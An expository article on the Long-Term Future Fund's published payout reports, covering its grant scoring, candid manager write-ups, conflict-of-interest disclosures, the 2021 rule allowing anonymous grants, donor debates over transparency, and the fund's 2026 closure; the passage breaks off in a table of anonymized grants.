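# The Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports: publishing the reasons for AI safety grants

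## The Long-Term Future Fund and its published grant reports

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations and granted the money to people and projects that its managers expected to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It was part of effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the ways of giving and working that do the most good. The fund opened in 2017, came to focus on risks from advanced AI, and closed in August 2026. It specialised in early-stage projects. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF and three other funds, counts more than 820 LTFF grants, worth just under $35 million in total. The LTFF reported that it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, averaging $34,600 each, between March 2022 and March 2023.

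For several years the fund managers also published payout reports, which were public posts listing the grants from one round or period. For many grants, the report included a write-up, usually under one manager's name, that explained why the fund had made the grant.

Donors to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) let its managers choose the grants. In September 2020 the fund explained that donors might want this because individuals cannot easily fund researchers and small projects themselves, and large grantmakers such as Open Philanthropy were less active in small grants. Larks, a donor who reviewed AI alignment organisations, argued that donors can judge for themselves the large organisations that advertise for money. Whenever the LTFF funded such an organisation, Larks said, it imposed a mild "tax" on donors who would have picked a different one. The fund manager Oliver Habryka found this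 argument reasonably compelling and counted it among the reasons to favour small projects.

Small projects are also the hardest for a donor to check. A graduate student or an independent researcher publishes no accounts and often has little public record. If, as EA Funds expects, most early-stage grants achieve little or nothing and a few large successes make up for the rest, a failed project is weak evidence of a bad decision. A donor who wants to judge the managers therefore has to look at their reasons for choosing the grants.

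When EA Funds surveyed donors in 2020, some were surprised at how many grants went to AI risk, and some wanted more legible grants, such as grants to established, reputable institutions. In 2023, a reader of the fund's explanation of its scoring commented that not knowing the LTFF's processes had been a reason to consider giving elsewhere, and that the recent posts would probably prevent this. The managers hoped for this effect, though this is only one reader's comment.

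### From application to payment

Each application went to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who assessed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could then score it too. If the average score exceeded the funding bar, the managers approved the grant. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 when the Long-Term Future Fund described this system in 2023.

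The funding threshold depended on how much money was available. The managers estimated that $5 million over six months would let them fund proposals with average scores down to 2.5, and $7.5 million would let them go down to 2.0. A hypothetical proposal with scores of 5, 2 and 1.5, which average 2.83, would have met the threshold in the spring of 2023 but missed it that August with the same scores.

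The scores were also rougher than a scale with decimals suggests. Managers mostly used them to estimate whether a grant would clear the bar, and took less care over applications that were plainly above or below it, so a 4 did not mean twice the expected good of a 2. Scores were occasionally published. In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), the managers disclosed that four of the six had given the maximum score to a $35,000 grant for John Wentworth's independent AI safety research.

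An average allows one enthusiastic manager to get a grant approved, and the managers intended this. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites and other infrastructure for people entering AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported it. Two other managers who examined it in detail were not convinced that it met the bar, and some worried that the group was spreading itself too thin, but the grant passed a vote. Linch Zhang explained that the managers generally leaned towards funding when one of them was very excited and the others were neutral, because they believed they would find more big successes by following one manager's strong conviction than by relying on mild agreement.

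The managers' approval of a grant was not final, because a host charity had to make the payment and was responsible for its legality. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was the first host. EA Funds later became a separate project within Effective Ventures, a larger charity. EA Funds and CEA set a target date of 1 July 2025 for leaving Effective Ventures together as one organisation under CEA's name.

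CEA, the fund's host, could stop a grant that the managers had recommended. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists two recommended grants that CEA did not approve. One, $20,000 for Lauren Lee to work on preventing burnout, did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. Lee submitted a revised version, which the managers recommended again, but CEA declined it as outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor funded the work instead. The second applicant, Mikhail Yagudin, also received private funding before CEA had decided. In late 2021 the managers themselves referred a $60,000 grant for independent study to a private funder because, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explain, the public benefit of such study can be hard to prove.

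### What a payout report contained

The earliest reports were brief. Nick Beckstead, who at first chose the grants alone, covered two of EA Funds' funds in a single report, *July 2018* (Beckstead, 2018). More than half of the LTFF money it reported went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research group. By then, MIRI was calling Beckstead the fund's "departing administrator" (MIRI, 2018). A committee took over, and in *November 2018* (EA Funds, 2018) it gave each grant about a paragraph and wrote throughout as "we".

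The April 2019 report introduced the format that made the reports distinctive. It opened with a list of grantees, giving the sum each received and the applicant's own one-sentence description of the project. Write-ups followed, grouped by the manager who wrote them: Helen Toner, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu and Habryka. The manager most excited about a grant usually wrote it up. This meant that the person who best understood the case for the grant explained it, but readers seldom heard from a manager who had scored it low. Length varied with the time each manager could spare, and Habryka's entries, which set out doubts as well as reasons, were far longer than the rest.

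Managers departed from this arrangement when they had a personal tie to a grantee or when someone else knew the case better. In EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), Zhu disclosed that one grantee had been a housemate when the fund made the grant, and added an assessment by Habryka to compensate. Jonas Vollmer, who was an adviser but not a manager, wrote one entry in EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020). From September 2020, some entries included recusal notes. For instance, Adam Gleave took no part in the discussion or vote on a grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Gleave was a PhD student.

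Lack of time limited the reports from early on. Habryka (2020) wrote all the entries for the November 2019 round in *Long-Term Future Fund*, kept them short because the team was busy with restructuring and fundraising, and published them six weeks after the payout date. The managers released a separate description of their whole grantmaking process with EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020). In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) announced that grantees could opt out of public reports. In the next report, which covered grants from August to December 2021, Asya Bergal, then chair, said she expected most grants to keep getting a single sentence.

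The last report changed who explained the grants. Zhang wrote up a selection of highlighted grants, including some that other managers had investigated, and each principal investigator reviewed the text. Readers of those entries got the reasons second-hand, but they also learned how far the managers had disagreed, which a supporter's own write-up tends to leave out.

### The reports in order

The table covers the payout reports from July 2018 onwards. A few headers conflict with the grants listed beneath them, and in those cases the table follows the list. The April 2020 header gives 13 grantees and $488,350, but the report lists 12 grants totalling $552,900. The November 2018 header gives four grantees, but the report lists five grants. For November 2019, Habryka (2019) gives a total of $466,000 on the official page and $471,000 in the forum version. In EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020),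 the header matches the list.

| Report | Paid | Grants | Total | Main authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | August 2018 | 4 | $917,002 | Beckstead |
| November 2018 | November 2018 | 5 | $95,500 | The committee jointly |
| April 2019 | March 2019 | 21 | $875,150 | Habryka, Toner, Wage, Zhu |
| August 2019 | August 2019 | 13 | $415,697 | Habryka, Toner, Zhu |
| November 2019 | November 2019 | 15 | $466,000 | Habryka |
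| April 2020 | April 2020 | 12 | $552,900 | Wage, Vollmer, Habryka, Toner, Gleave |
| September 2020 | September 2020 | 12 | $394,200 | Habryka, Gleave, Bergal, Wage, Toner |
| November 2020 | November 2020 | 11 | $505,000 | Habryka, Gleave, Bergal, Wage, Toner |
| May 2021 | To April 2021 | 27 | $1,650,795 | Bergal's team, with guest managers |
| July 2021 | To July 2021 | 18 | $982,469 | Bergal, Habryka, Gleave, Hubinger, Rodriguez |
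| December 2021 | August to December 2021 | 34 | $2,081,577 | Bergal, Habryka, Gleave, Hubinger |
| April 2023 | January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | Bergal, Zhang, Habryka, Parikh, Larsen, Graves |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5,363,105 | Zhang, with Parikh as chair and seven others |

The fund's grantmaking jumped in 2022. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers sixteen months of grants, and in an average quarter of that period the fund made more grants than in all of 2019. Bergal also worked for Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of the LTFF. In 2023 EA Funds set out to make itself more clearly independent of Open Philanthropy and announced that the LTFF's chair would step down. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, was chair by the time of the next report.

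The fund's managers accepted 37.4% of applications in the sixteen months to April 2023, counting those they rejected without a full review. Over the following eleven months they accepted 159 of 825, or 19.3%. The last report gave reasons for some of those 159 acceptances, but the reports didn't explain rejections, so donors couldn't read why the managers had turned down the other 666 applications.

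No later payout report seems to have appeared, although the Long-Term Future Fund (2024) announced a grant round for the first quarter of 2025. The fund instead published *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which describes fictionalised versions of applications that its managers had narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected. These examples show donors roughly where the fund sets its bar, but because they are fictionalised, readers cannot compare the grants with their outcomes.

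The reports in the table cover about 640 grants and $26 million. EA Funds' closing totals include about 180 more grants, worth more than $8 million. Part of that money dates from before July 2018, and much of the rest must date from after March 2024. Donors could read one-line entries for those later grants in EA Funds' public grants database.

### The closure in 2026

The EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) dates the announcement to 11 August 2026. Parikh gave the reasons in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, stressing that other managers might not share all of them. When the LTFF started, few others made grants in AI safety. By 2026 several grantmakers ran large programmes in the same areas, and the managers had other work they thought more valuable. The fund had always relied on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time running organisations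 or doing research. Parikh thought that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop deep views of a field, while CEA's way of working favoured people dedicated to grantmaking.

Legal difficulties had also frustrated the managers. The grants that most excited Parikh were often awkward for a host charity to make, because they went to individuals or for-profit companies, or funded work close to policy. Over time Parikh had begun to shape decisions around what CEA could handle. Parikh considered this compromise reasonable for CEA but did not want to keep making it.

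About $3.7 million remained. The managers kept control of three quarters of it to fund existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope. The other quarter was a seed grant to a new AI safety fund that EA Funds was setting up with a full-time team.

EA Funds could have given that team the old name, but Parikh objected that the LTFF's track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". A different team under the same name would begin with a reputation, good or bad, that it had not earned, whereas a new name would let donors judge it on its own decisions. The signed write-ups support Parikh's claim about the track record, since they attach millions of dollars in grants to the reasoning of identifiable people. The fund's history fits less well with the argument that a different team should have a new name. The LTFF kept its name in 2018 when a committee replaced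 Beckstead, and of the four managers who wrote the April 2019 report, only Habryka also helped write the last one. Donors who relied on the name had been trusting a changing group for years, though for most of that time some of the old managers stayed on to work with the new ones.

At least one large intermediary, Giving What We Can, treated the record as Parikh proposed. The organisation, which advises donors, had used the LTFF since 2023 as one of two grantmakers guiding its own pooled fund for catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* described the successor as "explicitly a new fund", and its donor page, *Effective Altruism Funds*, listed the new team as not yet evaluated.

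## Writing the reasons for a grant: depth and candour

Oliver Habryka began his part of the April 2019 report by saying he thought funders in effective altruism gave little feedback to the organisations they supported or turned down, usually for lack of time. He would therefore try to give the real reasons for each grant, his biggest hesitations, and enough of his general thinking to help readers understand his later decisions. He wrote that "more publicly defensible (or easier to understand) arguments" existed for some grants, but he gave the reasoning that had actually persuaded him instead, and apologised in advance that parts of it would be hard to follow.

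A grantmaker can honestly cite a researcher's good publications even if a colleague's recommendation decided the grant. But a donor who hears only about the publications will expect the fund to back other well-published people, and will misjudge the next round. A candid account of what decided the grant is a better guide to what the fund will do. It is often harder for outsiders to check, though, because the deciding reasons tend to rest on private conversations, impressions of character and half-formed theories about how a field makes progress.

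### Three write-ups from April 2019

Alex Turner, a PhD student in computer science, received $30,000. In a one-line description, Turner proposed a thesis on mild optimization and corrigibility, which concern AI systems that do not push their goals to extremes and that let people correct them. Turner had already designed a measure of how far an AI agent's actions change its surroundings. The hope was that designers could use such a measure to build, say, a machine that stops after making a few thousand paperclips.

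Habryka's published reasons show a donor that the grant was a bet on Turner's working habits and other researchers' opinions, whereas the one-line description would suggest that the fund believed in the research. Habryka thought the research very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment, and several researchers he had talked to agreed. He liked how Turner worked. Turner had reviewed a large number of mathematics textbooks in public, had started on open problems before finishing the standard reading, and had posted early ideas for criticism. Even so, Habryka would not have recommended the grant, or not one so large, if other researchers he trusted had not been excited about the impact measures. He said he was mostly deferring to them because he did not spend enough time on the field to put much weight on his own view. He did not name those researchers, so a donor cannot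 judge whether he had asked the right ones.

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, asked for $150,000 and got $70,000. The grant's summary line, "A major expansion of the Metaculus prediction platform and its community", did not show that the managers had declined more than half of the request. Habryka's main concern was that nobody worked on the project full time. He believed that such projects go much better with one dedicated champion, and Anthony Aguirre, the applicant, did not seem able to fill that role. He hoped the money would help to hire someone who could, though he left the team free to spend it differently. He could imagine funding the whole request if they found someone competent. He also worried about competition from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting group with far more resources, and admitted that he had not investigated Metaculus thoroughly. These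 reasons are easier to check than the ones for Turner's grant, since anyone can find out later whether Metaculus hired a full-time lead.

The $28,000 recommendation for Mikhail Yagudin was to buy copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a piece of fan fiction of about 2,000 pages in which Eliezer Yudkowsky teaches scientific reasoning through the plot. The organisers of two mathematics olympiads, the international one and one for European girls, would give the books as prizes to 650 participants. Habryka split the case into three questions:

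- What does the book do to its readers? A substantial number of the leading people in his community had joined because of it or credited it with shaping their approach. They included some of that round's grantees and some of the managers.
- Are olympiad participants the right readers? He thought so, because they are very able and young enough to change their plans.
- Can the team deliver? Habryka called this the weakest link. He did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement, but the team was coordinating with two groups that had done similar work, and he saw little that could go badly wrong.

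Because Habryka laid out the steps of his reasoning, a reader can look for the weak ones. The first is weaker than he acknowledged, because the people who credit the book are only those it influenced. He estimated its readership at hundreds of thousands or more but did not estimate how many of those readers it failed to influence.

### Short entries and personal ties

Other managers wrote far less. Matt Wage explained a $40,000 grant to Shahar Avin, who works on AI strategy, in two sentences. Besides stating what the money was for, Wage wrote only that "We think positively of Shahar's past work" and that several trusted people had recommended the grant. Alex Zhu justified three $30,000 grants in nearly identical words, saying that the research directions were promising and that Zhu learned a lot about AI safety from every conversation with the grantee. Researchers at MIRI would assess the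 results.

These entries may be just as honest as Habryka's. Wage may well have decided on exactly the grounds he gave, and Turner's grant also depended on recommendations from trusted people. But Habryka explained how much weight he gave the recommendations and what doubt they had to overcome, while a reader of Wage's entry cannot tell whether there were any doubts.

Zhu wrote that one of his grantees, Anand Srinivasan, had been the technical head of a software company "that he cofounded with me". He included this in Srinivasan's work history and did not call it a conflict of interest. Habryka was more direct about a $20,000 grant to Connor Flexman for independent research. He opened with his reasons for hesitating: he was the grant's main supporter, he and Flexman lived in the same group house, and he had seen no concrete evidence of Flexman's competence that an outsider could verify. He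 also edited his entry on the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and was to receive $150,000, the largest grant of the round. The edit disclosed that CFAR gave operational support to LessWrong, the discussion site Habryka ran, which technically made him a CFAR employee. He wrote that he felt no pressure to spare the organisation but was a tiny bit more hesitant to speak harshly of individuals who worked one floor away.

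Some managers supported grants to people with whom they had disclosed ties. Habryka was the main supporter of a grant to a housemate, and Zhu recommended one to a former business partner. However, Habryka told a commenter that managers with a conflict of interest abstained from scoring the application.

The labelling improved within months. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) published its August grants, Zhu added a note headed "Potential conflict of interest" to three of four entries, all about friends or housemates. Only one of the three also carried a second manager's assessment. When a reader asked how the managers handled such ties, a manager described the procedure in *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*. Whoever noticed a possible conflict recorded it in the shared spreadsheet of applications. The other managers then decided whether that person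 should withdraw from the vote, and so far they had always agreed with the person's own judgement. Any manager could veto any grant. The fund had no precise definition of a conflict and was discussing a formal policy.

One reader replied that this had been particularly helpful in deciding how far to trust the fund, and that they would have liked to see it in the report. That seems right, because a donor who knows about a manager's friendship can give less weight to that manager's enthusiasm, but also needs to know whether anyone without the friendship examined the case.

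### The argument in the comments

Habryka's April post drew more than 180 comments, and the book grant took the most criticism. One commenter argued that the grant felt right but lacked evidence and careful analysis. The commenter said that other books would be more relevant and cheaper than $43 a set if the aim was to interest olympiad winners in effective altruism, and that a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing. The commenter also thought these students hardly needed to be taught reasoning, and wrote that a newcomer who saw the grant would be "utterly disenchanted" with the whole movement. Others worried that recipients would look down on fan fiction, or would never start on four volumes when a booklet of the opening chapters might have drawn them in.

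Habryka replied that the aim was not recruitment, and that trying to persuade school students to join a movement would be wrong. The organisers had read this book and wanted to give it away, and he did not expect them to welcome the alternatives. He thought the students still had a lot to learn about judgement, partly because he had taken part in events that tried to teach it to olympiad winners. On evidence, he maintained that grantmakers in general should fund what they believe is most effective, even on grounds they cannot easily convey, and then work hard to explain what they can and seek out counterarguments. He thought his write-up was strong enough for someone who knew the field, though not necessarily for a complete outsider. This concedes much of the objection, because many of the fund's donors were outsiders to at least some of the fields it funded.

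A second dispute began after Habryka candidly answered a question about why the managers had rejected applications. One of his several reasons was that some plans seemed good but he had no time to assess the applicant. He added that this probably explained why grants went disproportionately to people the managers had already dealt with. A commenter responded that living near a grantmaker, or otherwise knowing one, should not be a key part of getting a grant. Another suggested judging proposals blind if the managers could not vet strangers.

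Habryka answered that he had never dealt directly with about six of the grantees he wrote up. He said that referrals and public writing mattered more than acquaintance, and that one applicant had benefited from a recommendation by the economist Tyler Cowen, whom Habryka barely knew. Vetting a stranger properly took another five to ten hours of interviews and reference checks. He estimated that this would add 250 to 500 hours to a round of about 100 applications, which had already taken about 80 hours, and he expected grants made without such checks to do more harm than good on average. He did not deny the real drawback the critics had found, but argued that the fund's managers, who all had other jobs, did not have time to fix it.

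Some commenters thought the criticism itself was the problem. One, who found the report more informative than a typical one from the charity evaluator GiveWell, warned that having to defend "all 14 of his detailed write-ups" against uncharitable and sometimes rude comments gave Habryka a strong reason not to write them again. Another predicted that fewer people would agree to become grantmakers, fewer still would publish their reasons, and grantees would be less willing to let them. A third had no complaint about giving away the books but thought that posting such details could be very bad publicity, and said the fund should either not make a grant like that one or make it in private.

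Critics can also give reasons that are easier to defend than their real ones. One commenter suggested that when people in the movement appealed to the "outside view" (how a proposal looks without inside knowledge), they sometimes really feared that an odd grant would damage the movement's reputation, but could not say so openly.

Habryka himself wanted people to voice their gut reactions, because a good criticism can be hard to state precisely. He was later quite happy with the discussion, and wrote at length again in August. When he kept his entries short that November, he blamed a lack of time. So the comments do not appear to have silenced him, but he was unusually willing to argue. There would be no evidence of anyone they deterred from becoming a manager or from writing more than two sentences.

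Some evidence suggests that detail attracted criticism. One commenter counted four grants in the thread, totalling $138,000, with unresolved objections from several people: the books, Metaculus, Flexman's research, and Lauren Lee's work on burnout. Habryka wrote up all four. But he also wrote 15 of the report's 23 entries, so this could be partly chance, and his grants may have been odder than the others.

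CEA did not approve two of those four grants, Lee's $20,000 and the $28,000 for the books, and private donors funded them instead. This is why the fund paid $875,150 rather than the $923,150 that the managers recommended. Habryka had warned commenters that one or two recommendations would probably fall through for logistical reasons. EA Funds did not explain why CEA was still undecided about the books when a donor funded them, so the objections may or may not have played a part.

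### What people meant by a risky grant

EA Funds described the LTFF as medium to high risk, where risk meant the chance that a grant would achieve little or nothing. Around the end of 2019 Habryka argued that people were instead worried about what he called "risk of abuse". In his view, they called a grant risky when outsiders could not easily judge the reasoning and the money went to someone close to the managers, because managers could use such grants to enrich themselves or their friends.

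Habryka's best example was the August grant of $36,635 to Chris Chambers, who was promoting a journal format designed to reduce publication bias in science. Any effect it had on the long-term future would be many steps removed, so Habryka counted it among the most uncertain grants the fund had made. Almost everyone he talked to considered it among the least risky. The case for it was public, and no manager stood to gain. People treated the recommendation for Lee as the riskiest, although Habryka thought it could do little harm. They complained that the fund was giving money to its friends.

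The April comments support him in part. Nobody objected to Turner's grant, though its sponsor expected the research to fail. The objections to funding Flexman and Lee also fit his account, since both grants relied on managers' personal confidence in people they knew or had heard good things about. The book grant does not fit, because Habryka did not know Yagudin and had published one of his three longest write-ups on the case. Commenters still attacked it more than any other grant, questioning whether the books would work and how funding them would look. Avin's grant also fits poorly, since Wage published almost none of the reasoning and no one complained.

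In the April thread, Habryka had offered a different explanation, which fits the book grant better. He said that how weird a project looks by ordinary standards was by far the best predictor of whether a major funder in effective altruism would support it, but only a mediocre predictor of its impact. On this account, publishing the reasons helps less than one might hope. Ben Pace, a LessWrong colleague who drafted some of the write-ups with Habryka, felt that the book grant was one of the "safest bets" in the round, but strangers who read the same reasoning thought it was a gamble. Much of the case depended on having met people the book had influenced, and a write-up could not give readers that experience.

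Habryka was generalising from conversations, and he said the idea was new and the other managers had not agreed on it. The person he was answering had meant the odds of success, and worried more about unconscious bias than about favouritism. Still, Habryka's theory gave him a practical reason to write at length, because managers can safely rely more on personal judgement if outsiders can check their reasoning for favouritism. This was only partly possible in Flexman's case. The public could learn about the shared house, but the evidence of Flexman's promise was mostly the good opinion of Habryka and people he had talked to.

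### Feedback for grantees and signals to applicants

The write-ups also gave grantees guidance they were free to ignore. A commenter asked why CFAR should get $150,000 without conditions when Habryka had listed so many worries: its founding staff had left, it was struggling to attract talent, and the remaining staff seemed to have lost interest in the introductory workshops he valued most. He replied that an outsider often cannot tell which changes are feasible, and that conditions give an organisation an incentive to do the minimum and hide the rest. He preferred to give the money without conditions and explain what would persuade him to give more, an approach also used for Metaculus.

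Candid feedback could also help the fund find its own mistakes. Habryka thought the founders of the EA Hotel, which gave cheap lodging in Blackpool to people working on effective altruism projects, had been too eager for press coverage. Greg, who ran it, replied that journalists had turned up uninvited, and Habryka marked his point as mostly false. But Habryka had emailed the criticism to the applicant before publishing it, so the correction did not depend on publication.

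Publication exposed grantees' weaknesses to readers, and some commenters mocked them. It also invited unfair comparisons. Someone reading Turner's entry alongside Avin's would think Avin's was the safer grant, when the only visible difference was that Wage had listed no doubts. Habryka noticed the problem, and warned in August that he had criticisms of almost every project the fund supported, and that adding them up would give a false picture of his "highly positive" view of the round. He gave an overall judgement instead, estimating very roughly that the August grants were 25% less cost-effective than April's, which few readers could have worked out from the individual entries.

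Applicants learned a lot from the published reasons. One commenter said that the April report had taught them what they might pitch to the fund. In August Habryka explained that he often backed a project, such as fiction about existential risk, because it was the only one of its kind to apply, and that he would have preferred a stronger version. Applicants could see from this which gaps they might fill. They could learn little from the short entry on Ought, a nonprofit working on AI alignment, in which Wage justified the $50,000 grant by saying that the approach was interesting and the team strong. Yet the grant was partly meant to show what sort of organisation the fund would support.

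Detailed reasons also make imitation easier. Habryka said he would like to fund more people who followed Turner's path, and he described it in enough detail for others to copy. Public textbook reviews were evidence of initiative partly because no funder had asked for them, so they are weaker evidence once applicants know that a funder values them. The advice to Metaculus carries less of this risk, because the team would gain a full-time lead even if it hired one only to please a funder. Habryka was wary of people tailoring their plans too closely to what excited him, but in August he thought the mix of his own interests and plans that applicants had come up with themselves was still about right.

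## Deciding what to publish about the people funded

When a grant goes to one person, the funder's published doubts are about that person, and anyone who searches for the name can find them years later. An organisation can respond to such doubts by replying, changing its plans or replacing its director. In a May 2021 write-up from EA Funds, a manager's main concern about a named researcher was that their earlier work had received only six citations. A donor could weigh this against the surrounding praise, but an employer skimming the page might not.

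It is harder to decide whether to publish information about health. In one April 2019 write-up, Habryka mentioned that the recipient had burned out in a previous job and said he hoped the grant would help with recovery. This was part of his case for the grant, because he thought people who burn out at valuable organisations should be able to afford time to recover. But the entry made a named person's burnout public, along with his admission that he did not know the person well enough to judge their work. It also went online while every grant in the round still awaited CEA's checks, so recipients were written about publicly before they could count on the money.

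Grantees sometimes disclose personal difficulties themselves. In a comment on the December 2021 report by Bergal and colleagues, one grantee wrote that a long low period had badly slowed the funded work and that the grant had made treatment easier to afford. Donors learned more from this comment than from most write-ups, but the grantee chose what to disclose and when.

### From full write-ups to private donors

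By the end of 2021 the fund had five ways of publishing, or not publishing, a grant to an individual. From the most disclosure to the least, they were:

1. A full write-up that the grantee could read first. By May 2021 the managers showed grantees all payout reports in draft.
2. A shorter write-up. The May 2021 report encouraged people who wanted less detail to apply anyway.
3. An anonymized report, which gave the amount and purpose but no name. Two grants in the May 2021 report, totalling $74,869, took this form.
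4. Inclusion in the totals only, which the managers used for two grants in the December 2021 report.
5. Referral to a private donor, who did not have to publish anything. The managers offered this in May 2021, and referred two grants worth $120,000 in that round.

The Fund referred some grants to private funders because of charity law, not privacy. This was the reason for both referrals in the December 2021 report, so the report named both people.

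Readers lose little when grantees see the draft if the manager keeps the criticism in, and some criticism clearly stayed in. In the December 2021 report, Bergal wrote in a named student's entry that she worried paying for undergraduate degrees would attract applicants who pretended to be interested in the fund's causes. The April 2023 report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) includes Parikh's write-up of a $72,827 workshop grant to Conjecture, an AI safety company. Parikh had concerns about the company's leadership and about what else it might do with the money the grant freed up. He judged that together these concerns cut the grant's cost-effectiveness to about a quarter. An update at the end relayed what the company said the workshop had led to. In another entry, Zhang called ties to effective altruism a liability in lobbying American regulators, and added that the grantee disagreed.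 However, readers cannot see what managers softened or cut after a grantee objected.

An anonymized report can keep most of the reasoning, so donors can check it without knowing who was funded. One of the two from May 2021 describes a grant to a PhD student who wanted to buy home office equipment, meal replacements and a cleaning service. Adam Gleave estimated that $20,000 a year would add two to eight hours of productive work a week, at $50 to $200 an hour. He would be very excited to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, would still weakly favour paying $100, and would lean against paying $200.

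Evidence about the person is harder to publish without revealing who they are. Gleave's write-up also gave the student's university, supervisor and stipend, and the date of an earlier grant from the fund, so a colleague could probably have identified them. Bergal later said that the fund's anonymous reports had been more detailed than people would like. By December 2021, some entries revealed much less. The entry for a $90,000 grant for six months of alignment research described the grantee only as having a strong track record. Another grantee appeared under a pseudonym, which is a useful compromise for someone who already writes under one.

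### The rule of November 2021

On 13 November 2021 EA Funds made public reports explicitly optional for applicants to all its funds. Its rule covered three situations:

- If an individual or a new organisation chose not to have a public report, this would "very rarely affect the chance that we fund you". EA Funds would contact anyone for whom it made a substantial difference.
- If an established organisation made the same choice, it "may slightly decrease the chance that we fund you". EA Funds was generally happy to leave individuals out of an organisation's report if the organisation asked.
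- If EA Funds was uncomfortable making a grant privately with its own money, it might ask to forward the application to private donors or other large funders.

When a commenter, Devon Fritz, asked for the reason, Bergal said that several people had told the managers they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. She sympathised, especially with individuals, who might worry about future jobs or need money for mental health support. She wanted the LTFF to become a good default source of money for individuals and new organisations, and thought funding more people was worth the loss of transparency. Her examples suggest why the rule was stricter with established organisations, for which a searchable public report is less of a risk.

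Applications rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Interest in AI safety was growing over the same period, so the rule may have contributed little to the increase. Many grant recipients asked for privacy, which is better evidence that people valued it, but this doesn't show how many would not have applied without it.

### What donors wanted to know

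Fritz proposed publishing the type of grant without naming the recipient. He doubted that paying for individuals' mental health support was the best way to improve the long-term future, and would be less likely to donate if the LTFF did much of it. If the fund reported, for example, that it had spent $100,000 on such support in the last quarter, he would have the information he needed without anyone being identified. Bergal liked the idea and guessed that most grantees would agree to something like it, but she wanted them to be free to refuse to have even a very broad category published.

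Later reports came close to what Fritz had asked for. The April 2023 table has 69 rows marked "Anonymous", each with an amount, a month and a short purpose. Some of the purposes are specific, such as attending two cybersecurity conferences ($5,550), while others are vague, such as "AI safety research" ($1,500). None of these rows mentions mental health, and neither do the 25 anonymized grants in the last report. The fund may have made no such grants, or the recipients may have been among those who wanted no public report, so Fritz still could not have answered his question.

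In April 2022 Parikh, who had just taken over EA Funds, told another worried donor that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders so that donors' money did not go to projects they could not see. Later figures don't support this. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the LTFF itself paid for 52 grants without public reports and referred only two grants to other funders. Parikh also said that EA Funds mostly suited donors who were happy to rely on its managers' judgement, and that others might do better elsewhere.

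Robert Jones, another commenter, pointed out that Giving What We Can was recommending such funds to "most people", who cannot assess the managers. None of the four funds' pages had a warning for donors that some grants might go unreported. Zhang acknowledged a "communication mismatch". In April 2024 a reader noted that Giving What We Can was still promoting the funds in the same way. This seems the strongest of the complaints, because Parikh's defence works only if donors know what they are agreeing to.

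The argument was sharper in the longer discussion under EA Funds' announcement. One commenter said they would trust the managers' judgement if they could verify what the managers had decided, but that the fund was now a black box which might be paying its managers' friends. Another thought a fund did not have to publish its full reasoning but did have to account for money it held on trust. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022. A commenter then asked whether EA Funds had reconsidered how far the public should trust organisations that do not share where their money goes, but EA Funds kept the rule.

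A fund manager, hurt by a comparison with con artists, replied that a public list of grantees would not prove that nobody was stealing money, because outsiders would also need to know who all the donors were. The manager added that charities normally leave such checks to accountants and auditors. This is a fair answer about fraud, since a list of FTX's grants would not have revealed what was wrong with FTX, but it is weaker about favouritism. An auditor can confirm that the money reached a real person for the stated purpose, but is unlikely to ask whether that person was a manager's housemate, the kind of tie that the 2019 write-ups disclosed.

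Charity law required some disclosure of larger grants to organisations, but almost none of grants to individuals. According to one critic, Effective Ventures, then the host charity, listed its grantees in its annual trustees' report but left out individuals and anyone receiving less than £25,000. The fund manager replied that almost all the private grants probably went to individuals. If so, the trustees' report would have identified few of the private grantees.

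### Proposed limits

Several people suggested compromises. One was to let donors fund only publicly reported grants. Someone replying on behalf of EA Funds said this would change nothing, because there were few private grants and a small share of donors gave most of the money, so other people's donations would cover the private grants. In 2023 a manager was more open to the idea and gave an example. If 10% of the money went to anonymous grants and donors restricted 80% of donations to public ones, half of what the remaining donors gave would go to anonymous grants, and they might then object too. The manager also raised the idea of showing private write-ups to people who gave above a certain amount, if the grantee agreed.

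Other proposals would have limited the privacy itself. One commenter favoured robust pseudonyms for small grants and junior researchers, but wanted more disclosure once someone was receiving around $200,000 for a year's full-time work. This would have changed little, because few if any of the anonymized grants were salaries that large. Critics also called for a cap on the share of money going to undisclosed grants and for stricter conflict-of-interest rules when the recipient's name was secret. One wanted EA Funds to rule out secret grants to other projects inside Effective Ventures, where the funder and the recipient would belong to the same charity. Another proposal would have had a jury of donors, sworn to confidentiality, vote on whether a grant and its secrecy were reasonable. That would have addressed the worry about favouritism better than an audit, but it would have taken up time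 the managers were already short of.

### How much the fund left out

The managers did not total the anonymized grants in the first two periods below, so those figures come from adding up the entries.

| Report | Months | No public report | Money | Anonymized | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 5 | 2 of 34 (5.9%) | Not stated | 6 of 34 (17.6%) | $192,262 (9.2%) |
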